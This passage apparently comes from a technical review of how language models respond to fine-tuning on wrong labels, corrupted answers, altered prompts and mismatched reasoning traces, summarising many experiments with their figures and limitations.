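Llama-2's chat versions were trained with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, so this experiment does not show which stage produced the deeper improvement. Raghavendra and colleagues used only SFT, and their results show that it can improve reasoning as well as style.

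### The length of the shortest program

"Superficial" has meant several things so far: few examples, a short prompt or a change to one layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put these on one scale in February 2026 with their measure of task complexity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given access to θ

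The program is a Python script together with any prompt, training data or added weights it needs. The model's own weights and standard software libraries are not counted. If C is small for a pre-trained model but large without one, pre-training has supplied most of the information the task requires.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that stored a prompt, a few training examples on which the program then fine-tunes the model, or the small matrices that LoRA produces. Prompts gave the best results for very short programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and LoRA matrices for the longest.

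Some of the programs are very short. One of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the pre-trained Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the pre-trained models had scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, about 500 bytes raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, the models needed a little over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores.

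The researchers then compared versions of the same model from different points in training. With randomly initialized weights, the best program they found for Olmo3-7B reached only 1.1% on GSM8K. With pre-trained weights, the best program reached 67.6% but needed about 625 kilobytes. For the version that had also gone through post-training, which includes SFT and the stages after it, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. The researchers interpret this to mean that pre-training makes a good score reachable, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

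This is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' results. A short program may be enough for a respectable score, while the last few points take much more information. For the smaller SmolLM3, GSM8K accuracy kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself if each of its three billion weights takes 16 bits. A change of that size is hard to call superficial, although there may be a shorter program that nobody has found.

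Task complexity also vindicates the hypothesis partly by changing it to allow fine-tuning to add a small amount of information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues criticize Chen and colleagues for equating superficial changes with changes to the final layer, and the two do differ. In Llama-2-7B that layer contains about 131 million weights, so a change confined to it can still take a long program to describe.

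The program length measures only the finished program, and the search for it may have used much more data and computation. The post-training data for SmolLM3 and Olmo3 also included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the fall in program length on those tasks.

### Drawing out an ability or creating one

Researchers disagree about whether post-training can create abilities. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning after fine-tuning on only 1,000 samples. It takes this as evidence that the model could already reason and learned only to write its reasoning out, and it concludes that post-training cannot draw out an ability that pre-training did not supply. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong because reinforcement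 learning on mathematics problems can teach base models to write long chains of thought and raise their scores on many reasoning tests.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as already having an ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls training elicitation if it only makes already accessible behaviour more reliable, and creation if it expands what the model can reach. Both SFT and reinforcement learning can do either. But the boundary depends on how thoroughly the base model is tested. A base model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

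*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that how much fine-tuning adds depends on the base model and the task. It cites experiments in which reinforcement learning taught a base model to combine skills it already had, even though researchers had withheld examples of the combination. SFT can also add some facts absent from pre-training. The claim that pre-training sets an absolute limit on what a model can do is therefore too strong, but much of what looks like a new ability may be an existing one that fine-tuning made reliable.

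Whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new ability or brings out one it already had matters less for robustness to errors than it may seem. If fine-tuning on correct solutions raises a model's success rate from 5% to 50%, wrong solutions could prevent most of that gain in either case.

In one experiment by Misra and colleagues, SFT supplied little more than form. They fine-tuned a small model on as few as eight three-line examples with wrong sums. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 69.3% on GSM8K, compared with 60.7% when SFT had used correct GSM8K solutions. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to thousands of problems, so the model could learn from it the content that its SFT examples got wrong.

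### Little data and wrong data

A model that needs only a few good examples can still be harmed by bad ones, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that quality matters more than quantity. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, with and without filters for quality and style, and ChatGPT graded the model's answers on a six-point scale. Filtering raised the average score by half a point, but training on up to 16 times as much filtered data did not raise it further. The filters removed answers that were short or in the first person as well as those that readers had scored low, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of factual errors.

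Hewitt and colleagues' success without questions might seem to show that the match between question and answer is unimportant. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with prompts point the other way. They put six examples in the prompt of the base model Llama-3.1-8B and varied what the examples contained:

| Examples in the prompt | MT-Bench score, opening questions |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 |
| Questions with correct answers | 7.81 |
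| Answers without questions | 6.98 |
| Each question with the next question's answer | 2.13 |
| Questions with answers to other questions of the same type | 5.49 |

Putting answers without questions in the prompt helped, but attaching the same answers to the wrong questions lowered the score far below that of a prompt with no examples. When the questions are missing, the model can use what it learned in pre-training about which answer fits which question, whereas mismatched pairs give it evidence against that knowledge. The numbers do not carry over directly to SFT, because these examples did not change the model's weights and an irrelevant answer is a cruder mistake than a plausible falsehood. But the results undermine the assumption that a model takes only the format from an example.

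Fine-tuning changes behaviour easily, which is also a reason for concern. If 30 conversations can make a model much better at conversing, a few dozen bad examples might do comparable damage. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten samples compromised a model's safety training.

Task complexity, which is measured in bits, supports the same conclusion. A program that stores training examples compresses them with the model itself, so a token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. This is the SFT loss in different units. With the probabilities used earlier for who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles Darwin" takes about 1.2 bits to store and the false answer "Herman Melville" about 6.8. Both amounts are negligible compared with a program of 4,358 bits.

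A general habit of giving false answers may need hardly more information. The instruction "Answer every question incorrectly." takes 272 bits even without compression, and a capable model that already follows instructions could act on it using what it knows. The definition of task complexity covers this task as well as mathematics, because it allows any scoring rule, including one that rewards wrong answers.

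## Experiments that corrupt labels and short answers

To measure the effect of wrong targets directly, researchers replace a known share of the targets in a fine-tuning set, train a model on the result and score it on test questions with correct answers. Labels and short answers suit these experiments because each one is plainly right or wrong. The results broadly follow the averaging argument, in that scattered errors do less harm than consistent ones. But models often lose accuracy at error rates well below the theoretical limit.

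### Wrong targets and misspelled inputs

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) compares errors in the target with errors in the input. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion) to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate from English to French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples, either by replacing the target with a wrong one or by keeping the target and adding typing errors to about 10% of the input words or grammatical errors to about 15%.

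Typing and grammatical errors made little difference. None of these runs scored more than about two points below clean fine-tuning, and several scored higher. Wrong targets had much larger effects:

| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | No errors | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
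| Reviews, Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The scores are accuracy for reviews, word overlap with the correct answer for questions, and BLEU for translation.

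The two kinds of corruption differ in severity as well as position. A wrong target replaces everything the loss is computed on, whereas a few misspelled words usually leave the input understandable and the target correct. The experiment therefore does not show that input errors are harmless however severe they are.

The number of possible wrong answers also seems to matter. A review label can be flipped to only one alternative, and with 40% of labels flipped, Qwen2 ended up 12 points below its accuracy before any fine-tuning. For translation, the wrong targets were unrelated French sentences that had little in common with each other. With 40% of targets wrong, Qwen2 and Llama-2 each lost only about two BLEU points and still translated far better than before fine-tuning. But varied wrong answers did not always limit the damage. Those for the passage questions also came from random other examples,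 and Qwen2 lost 18 points on that task.

GPT-2 lost nearly two-thirds of its translation score. It could hardly translate before fine-tuning, so it had little relevant ability from pre-training. But the researchers also trained it for 30 epochs on this task, compared with three for Qwen2 and ten for Llama-2, which gave it more time to memorize wrong sentences.

### How far the model comparison can be trusted

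Llama-2's scores did not fall steadily as the share of wrong targets rose. On passage questions, the model did much better with 40% of the targets wrong than with 30%, and on reviews it did better with 30% wrong than with none. Results probably varied a great deal from one training run to the next, since more errors are unlikely to have helped.

The researchers checked this by repeating Llama-2's review training at a 40% error rate with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, compared with 94% or more for the same seeds with clean data. The first run showed no damage, but the third fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, either because the model had learned to give the opposite label or because it often gave no valid label. Because accuracy varied so much between seeds, Llama-2's 85.1% in the main results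 is weak evidence that it resists errors better than Qwen2.

The choice of examples to corrupt also mattered. GPT-2 scored 75.5% when the researchers flipped the labels of reviews that strongly influenced the model, and 82.3% when they flipped the same share at random. The main results include the 75.5% figure, so at least some of them come from a harsher test than random error.

Model size and fine-tuning method changed together in these experiments. The researchers updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained the other two models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights in compressed form. To separate the two factors, they also trained GPT-2 with LoRA on reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. It scored 73.9%, about the same as with full fine-tuning. This suggests that the method made little difference there, but the comparison covers only one model and one task. The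 result is also compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that LoRA helps mainly against scattered errors, since a flipped label has only one possible wrong value.

### Where the errors show inside the models

The same researchers compared the internal states of models trained on wrong targets with those of models trained on clean data. They first looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Wrong targets changed attention more than input errors did in almost every case, but the changes were small, and the tokens that received the most attention stayed in nearly the same order.

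The differences were larger in the representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researchers measured similarity with CKA, which is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way relative to one another. The early layers of the two models remained similar, but the later layers usually diverged. Ordinary variation between runs cannot account for the change, because two models trained on clean data with different seeds had a similarity of at least 0.89, whereas values for models trained with errors fell to between 0.11 and 0.42.

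To find out which layers held information about the answer, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's output for the reviews. For the other tasks, they passed each layer's output straight to the model's final step and checked how highly that step ranked the first token of the correct answer. The later layers generally held more information about the answer, and fine-tuning on wrong targets also changed these layers most.

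Training on flipped labels changed the model's internal states even on reviews where its prediction stayed the same. For Qwen2, with 40% of review labels flipped, the final layer's similarity to the clean model was 0.61 on these reviews, compared with 0.26 on reviews where the prediction changed. Accuracy alone therefore understates how much the errors altered the model.

These findings fit the idea that wrong targets mainly affect how a model turns its reading of a text into an answer, but they don't test it directly, because small differences in early layers can grow in later ones. The researchers also compared two fine-tuned models with each other, so the results cannot show how much of the original model's knowledge either one kept.

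### Errors that fall on the most plausible alternative

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, November 2026) separates the number of errors from where they fall. Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya, a 395-million-parameter encoder. Laya reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support request, and gives each option a probability rather than writing text. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test examples.

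The researchers introduced errors in two ways. Random errors replaced the correct option with any of the others. Confusable errors always replaced it with the wrong option that models trained on clean data rated most plausible. For example, many requests about logging in received the label for password problems. As a comparison without pre-training, Khan and Misri used the same labels to train a simple classifier that counts short sequences of words and characters.

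| Wrong labels | Laya | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 75.8% |

Laya lost 0.2, 3.4 and 8.7 points at the three rates of random error, and 7.4 points with 20% confusable errors. Replacing random errors with confusable ones at the 20% rate increased the loss almost as much as doubling the number of random errors. Each result with errors comes from a single run, although four runs on clean data differed by only about 0.1 points. The result at 10% is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

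According to the averaging argument, confusable errors at a rate of 20% should do no harm if every message has one certain answer and the data are unlimited. But Laya had fewer than 3,000 examples, and some messages were probably close to the border between two options. The first correct answers it lost were the ones the clean model had been least confident about. Khan and Misri did not test errors that always fell on one implausible option, so they cannot separate the extra harm caused by the errors being plausible from that caused by their agreeing with each other. They also used the test messages to identify confusable options, which may exaggerate the effect.

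With random errors, Laya lost about half as many points as the simple classifier. Its advantage was smaller with confusable errors, where it lost 7.4 points and the classifier lost 10.1. Pre-training may explain part of Laya's advantage, but the two systems also differ in design and training method.

The wrong labels did more harm than leaving those examples out would have. At a 20% error rate, about 2,270 of the training labels were still correct, but Khan and Misri roughly estimate that the model was only as accurate as one trained on 1,100 clean examples if the errors were random, or 455 if they were confusable. Removing the wrong examples would probably have restored nearly all the lost accuracy, since a model trained on 2,108 clean examples scored 87.0%. Errors also did more harm when there were fewer examples. Random errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on half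 the dataset, compared with 3.4 points on the full dataset.

Laya's probabilities changed as the averaging argument predicts. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 40% random errors, the model still chose the right option 78% of the time, but its average confidence was about 54%, 24.3 points below its accuracy. A system that acts only when confidence is high would therefore have become much less useful than one would expect from the accuracy alone. However, the training procedure also adjusted the probabilities using a sample that contained wrong labels, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this adjustment from the effect of training on wrong labels.

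To see which type of error is more realistic, Khan and Misri had a language model from another family label the test messages. Its labels differed from the originals on 3.5% of them. In 16 of the 33 differences on multiple-choice questions (48%), it chose the confusable option, compared with the 27% expected if it had picked at random among the wrong options. The sample is small, but it suggests that labelling models' mistakes are more harmful than random errors at the same rate.

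### When every answer is wrong

An earlier experiment, reported in *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024), raised the error rate to 100%. Cho built a set of about 20,000 examples from nine existing datasets on science, common sense, reasoning and programming, seven of which consist of multiple-choice questions. For each multiple-choice question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the correct answer and a false one for a randomly chosen wrong answer. The programming datasets have no answer options, so Cho created errors by pairing problems with the answers to other problems.

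Cho fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 on this set at five error rates. Examples that were wrong at one rate stayed wrong at every higher rate, which removed one source of variation. The tests included MMLU, a collection of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, many of which the training data did not cover.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | 0% wrong | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
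|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1, MMLU | 45.7% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 26.5% |
| LLaMA 2, MMLU | 55.1% | 57.5% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 49.3% | 19.7% |
| LLaMA 1, average of all tests | 53.6% | 54.7% | 52.8% | 52.1% | 50.1% | 48.0% |
| LLaMA 2, average of all tests | 56.2% | 57.0% | 55.8% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 45.7% |

Clean fine-tuning raised LLaMA 2's MMLU score by only 2.4 points, and with 25% of the targets wrong, the model scored slightly lower than before fine-tuning. It looks robust up to an error rate of 75% only when compared with clean fine-tuning, since at that rate it scored just eight points lower. LLaMA 1 gained more from clean data and still scored above its starting point on MMLU with half the targets wrong.

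At an error rate of 100%, LLaMA 2 scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Most likely, the model still recognized many of the right answers and avoided them. The score could also be this low if the model often failed to name any option, but in Cho's examples it named a wrong one and sometimes gave a reason for it. It recommended seeing an engineer when sick, and it said that humans live on the Sun because the Sun gives the Earth heat and light.

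If the fine-tuned model always avoided the right answer when it knew it and guessed otherwise, its score of 19.7% means that it knew the answer to about 21% of the questions, because a quarter of its guesses on the other 79% would succeed. If the original model answered correctly whenever it knew the answer and guessed otherwise, its score of 55.1% means that it knew about 40%. On these assumptions, fine-tuning on falsehoods led the model to avoid the right answer on about half of the questions whose answers it had known. It may have lost its knowledge of the other half or used it inconsistently.

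The steep fall between 75% and 100% is consistent with the averaging argument, which puts the limit at (K − 1)/K, or 75% for four options. At that rate, the data favour no option, so they don't train the model out of the preference for right answers that it acquired in pre-training. Above 75%, the right option becomes the least common. At 100%, the wrong answers are still random, but the model can learn from them never to choose the right one.

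Cho did not test this explanation, and the match is only approximate. The training questions had from two options, in the WinoGrande dataset, to eight, in QASC, so the limit ranged from 50% to 87.5%. Cho also tested no error rates between 75% and 100%, so the results don't show where the fall began. LLaMA 1 had already dropped almost nine points between 50% and 75%.

The damage varied widely across tests. On a test of combining concepts, LLaMA 2 scored 68.9% after fine-tuning on clean data and 15.5% after fine-tuning on only wrong targets. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it fell only from 78.4% to 77.8%. It lost two points on OpenBookQA and about five on WinoGrande, even though the training set included wrong answers from both datasets. An average over many tests is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any one of them.

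Over five epochs, average performance declined steadily only when all the targets were wrong. Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on the correct version of the data, and most test scores recovered substantially, though not quite to the level of a model trained on correct data from the start. This recovery suggests that much of the model's knowledge had survived, since 20,000 examples could hardly have retaught it everything in these tests.

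### Whether more capable models are more sensitive

Cho concluded that more capable models are more sensitive to wrong data, because LLaMA 2 started ahead of LLaMA 1 but finished behind it. This fits the argument that training on a false answer makes a model more likely to give false answers in general only if that answer contradicts what the model has already learned. But the conclusion rests on two models, and LLaMA 2 fell behind on average only when every target was wrong.

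Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) found similar results in a larger set of models. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, they fine-tuned 12 instruction-tuned models of up to four billion parameters on data in which 25% to 100% of the answers were wrong. Some wrong answers belonged to a different question, and others were on topic but contradicted the correct answer or the instructions.

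The models were slow to adopt unrelated answers. Average accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to nearly zero as the share of these answers in the training data rose to 100%. The models learned to contradict sooner, and many gave contradictory answers when only 25% of their training targets were contradictory. Models that followed the majority of their targets would not have done this, because three-quarters were still correct. However, another language model judged whether the answers fitted the pattern, and the researchers told it to ignore factual accuracy, so the finding may overstate how common contradictory answers were.

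Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families adopted the contradictory pattern more readily than smaller ones. Phi-4-mini, the most accurate model before training, lost the most accuracy. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse". Part of it may be less surprising than the name suggests, because an accurate model has more accuracy to lose, and a weak model may fail to contradict the correct answer because it cannot identify it.

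Larger models are not always more sensitive to errors. In the April 2026 experiments, Llama-2 lost less performance than the much smaller Qwen2 when the translation targets were unrelated sentences. These targets don't express a consistent falsehood, so a model that knows the right answer can't infer a rule from them, and its knowledge may help it treat them as exceptions.

### Errors in the prompt

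Fine-tuning usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, so errors in the prompt should do little harm. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested this in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* with about 123,000 training examples. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions and left the answers intact. After training with every instruction altered, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 80.0% on GSM8K, compared with 80.6% after training on clean instructions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.4% in both cases.

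Training on altered instructions sometimes improved performance on altered instructions at test time. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks with all instructions altered, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 50.6% after training on clean instructions and 54.8% after training with half of them altered. The base model had scored 54.9%, so including altered instructions in training prevented a decline more than it improved the model.

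The solved examples in a prompt can also be wrong, even when the target is right. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on several hundred tasks. Each prompt had a description of the task and one solved example. In one version of the data, the example's answer had the right form but was incorrect. With up to 50 training examples per task, models trained on these prompts did almost as well on new tasks as models trained on correct ones. With 200 per task, the models trained on correct prompts did slightly better.

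The targets in this experiment stayed correct, so the model could learn each task from them and make little use of the misleading example. The result is therefore not evidence that wrong targets are harmless. When Kung and Peng put misleading examples in the prompts at test time, the scores of all the models fell.

They also found that, on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, T5 scored about 13% before fine-tuning and 43% after training on a single example per task. Random guessing among the permitted answers scored 42.6%. Over the same training, the share of responses that were permitted answers rose from 27% to 97%. Nearly all of the early gain could therefore have come from learning the form of an answer, which a model can learn from wrong targets as well as right ones. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52%, clearly above guessing.

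### Puzzles with partly correct answers

In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on puzzles of this kind whose answers were all wrong. The model still gradually became better at solving new puzzles over many epochs.

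The wrong answers were often partly right. For a puzzle with N people, Xie and colleagues picked a number from 1 to N and switched the roles of that many randomly chosen people. If the correct answer was knight, knave, knight, a wrong answer might change only the first role. They suggest that the model learned to reason from the roles that remained correct.

The amount of correct information was smaller than this explanation might suggest. If each number from 1 to N is equally likely, the expected share of switched roles is

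(N + 1) / (2N)

On average, 75% of the roles were wrong in puzzles with two people, 60% in those with five and 56% in those with eight. Since each role has only one alternative, a vote on each person separately would favour the wrong role. For a five-person puzzle, the most common target would be the exact opposite of the solution, with a probability of 20%, and the complete solution would never appear.

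Some of the improvement may have come from learning the form of the answer, as in Kung and Peng's experiments. Before fine-tuning, Llama3-8B solved almost none of the three-person puzzles. A model that learned only to assign everyone a role, and guessed which one, would solve one in eight. Learning the form is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the prompt in the main test included a solved example that showed the original model what form to use.

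GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, solved 63% of two-person puzzles and 42% of three-person puzzles before fine-tuning. Training on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers did not improve it on five-person puzzles and made it worse at easier ones. When at most half of the training answers were wrong, it improved on puzzles of various sizes. With half the answers wrong, only about 30% of the individual roles were wrong, compared with 60% when every answer was wrong. These results fit the averaging argument, which predicts improvement only when most of the roles are correct, but Llama3-8B improved even when most were wrong.

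## Experiments that corrupt reasoning traces

An error can occur in many more places in a reasoning trace than in a label. A single digit may be wrong, or a step that later steps depend on, or the whole argument, and the final answer can still be right in each case. Some researchers have concluded that the content of a trace hardly matters, while others found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong traces grew. Differences in what they changed in the traces and how capable the model was before fine-tuning explain much of the disagreement.

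### Errors that stay local and errors that spread

In 2024, Havrilla and Iyer compared errors added to a finished trace (static noise) with errors that enter during the computation and affect later steps (dynamic noise). They fine-tuned Pythia-410m on 20,000 arithmetic problems. For addition, each target showed the sum worked column by column, followed by the result.

Static noise changed each digit of the target with a fixed probability and left the question intact. When 70% of the digits in every target were changed, the model still solved new additions perfectly, but at 90% it learned nothing. A model trained to give the sum directly, without a trace, was far more fragile. Its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of corrupted examples, and the number of wrong digits in each example made little difference.

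The failure at 90% seems to match the limit of (K − 1)/K for ten options, but the match depends on how the researchers chose the new digits, and they say only that they flipped digits at random. If they always replaced a digit with a different one, all ten digits were equally common at a rate of 90% and the limit applies exactly. If the replacement could be the same as the original, the correct digit still appeared 19% of the time, compared with 9% for each wrong one, and the model failed below the limit. In a finer series of tests, accuracy on addition was already falling from a rate of about 75%, earlier than the limit predicts in either case. One likely reason is that the limit assumes a clean question, whereas this model had to predict each digit from earlier digits that were mostly wrong.

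The model tolerated less noise when it had to find the median of a list. Changing 25% of the digits did little harm, but at high rates accuracy dropped to about half. Most of the remaining errors were on lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle numbers. The model could still sort the list and copy a number, but it had not reliably learned to divide by two. Havrilla and Iyer observed something similar in multiplication and division, where the traces didn't show the working for the intermediate additions and subtractions. Local errors therefore did more harm where a trace skipped part of the working.

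Dynamic noise did more damage at lower rates. When the researchers altered more than about 30% of the numbers as the program computed them, the model could not reliably learn the division needed for the median. Above 50%, it failed on every task. Their explanation is that the steps after such an error are also wrong, so the model cannot rely on them. However, the percentages are not directly comparable, because one dynamic error changes many later digits and can make the trace much longer.

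### Wrong digits and broken order in long solutions

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested much longer traces on a larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 solutions that another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, generated for hard mathematics problems. The solutions contain false starts, checks and changes of approach, followed by a tidy explanation of the answer. They then altered the solutions in various ways and trained a separate copy of the model on each version.

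| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Correct | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced | 36.7% | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 33.3% | 62.3% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7% | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |
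| 33% of steps deleted | 23.3% | 62.3% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 26.7% | 53.5% |
| All steps deleted | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| 33% of steps taken from other problems | 33.3% | 63.7% |
| 67% of steps taken from other problems | 20.0% | 52.0% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 10.0% | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit of fine-tuning depends on the structure of a trace and hardly at all on the content of its individual steps. Compared with training on correct traces, training on solutions with wrong final answers lowered the average score by only 3.2 points, and replacing 70% of the digits lowered it by 4.3. But correct traces had raised the average by only 9.6 points, so wrong answers removed a third of the benefit and wrong digits almost half. The AIME scores are also coarse because the exam has only 30 problems, and the scores for correct traces and for traces with half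 their digits replaced differ by a single problem.

The result for digits fits the averaging argument. Li and colleagues drew each new digit at random from 0 to 9, so it sometimes matched the original. When they replaced 70% of the digits, the correct digit still appeared 37% of the time, and each wrong digit only 7%. When they replaced every digit, all ten were equally common, and the model scored far below its level before fine-tuning. The content of the steps therefore clearly matters once the traces no longer favour the right digits. Li and colleagues did not test rates between 70% and 100%, where the limit would show most clearly.

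Changing the order or selection of steps removed all the benefit of fine-tuning. The model trained on fully shuffled traces began more than 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on steps from other problems, the model might write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". These models had learned the phrases of careful reasoning but not when to use them. Removing all such phrases from otherwise intact traces lowered the average score by only 3.3 points.

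The distinction between structure and content is less clear than the conclusion suggests, because a step from another problem may be correct in its original solution but has both the wrong content and the wrong position in the new one. These tests altered only the exploratory part of each solution and kept the correct explanation at the end. The explanations did not offset the incoherent reasoning before them, and the model trained on steps from other problems scored 12 points lower than it had before fine-tuning.

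The benefit of fine-tuning also depended heavily on the length of the solutions. When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on short solutions from an existing dataset, it averaged 43.8%, about 13 points below its starting score. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84.8% of the problems in one of the four tests. It may therefore have known most of the mathematics it needed and learned mainly to explore and check its work at length, which it could still learn from solutions whose digits were often wrong.

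### Traces that belong to another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and paired each problem with the complete trace from another. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training target listed the squares that A*, a standard search algorithm, had examined, and then gave a correct path. In the swapped version, the list came from an unrelated maze with a different start and goal, but the final path was still correct for the maze the model had to solve.

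The main models had no pre-training. They used the design of a small Qwen model, with the vocabulary reduced to 944 tokens, and started from random weights. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained model, using LoRA and traces written in ordinary sentences. The models in the table all trained on mazes from one generator, and the other two columns show how well they solved kinds of mazes they had not trained on.

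| Model and targets | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| From scratch, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| From scratch, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
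| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Models trained from scratch did about as well with swapped traces as with correct ones, and far better with either than with paths alone. In a second pair of models, trained on more open mazes, the one trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% and the one trained on correct traces scored 56.2%. Swapped traces still gave higher scores when the researchers repeated the training with different initial weights. These models had no pre-training, so it cannot explain their tolerance of swapped traces.

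The final paths were always correct, so the experiment tests the effect of irrelevant reasoning, not wrong answers. The loss always rewarded the right path, and a model could learn to write out some maze's trace and then ignore it. It is still unclear why writing such a trace should help. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may act like an addition to the prompt that makes a good answer more likely, whether or not people can understand them.

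They also found that, in a smaller dataset, accuracy fell when they swapped some of the traces but recovered when they swapped nearly all of them. Perhaps a model can learn to rely on its traces or to ignore them, but cannot tell which to do when the data contain both intact and swapped traces. Havrilla and Iyer saw a similar pattern when they deleted lines from traces for addition. Accuracy was lowest, at about 60%, when they deleted 75% of the lines from every trace, and rose to 91% when they deleted every line.

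Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results for Qwen3-8B as largely consistent with those for the smaller models. That is true when comparing against the model before fine-tuning, but Qwen3-8B did about as well or better with no traces. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, while swapped traces slightly lowered it. The pre-trained model could therefore benefit from what a trace contained. The researchers note that it may have seen mazes in pre-training and needed to learn only the answer format, which would explain its high score with paths alone.

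Training on swapped traces also fails when problems need many steps. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated word problems that take up to 15 operations to solve. A model trained on traces from other problems still answered 82% of new problems correctly, but its accuracy fell steeply as the number of operations grew. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On problems longer than any in its training data, it did little better than the 15% it would have got by always answering zero. A model trained on correct traces solved 98.8% of problems with fifteen operations and 58% of those with twenty-three.

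A trace about another problem cannot store the intermediate results of the one being solved, so the model has to calculate them internally, which it can apparently do for only a few operations. Tests on easy problems can therefore make the content of traces seem unimportant.

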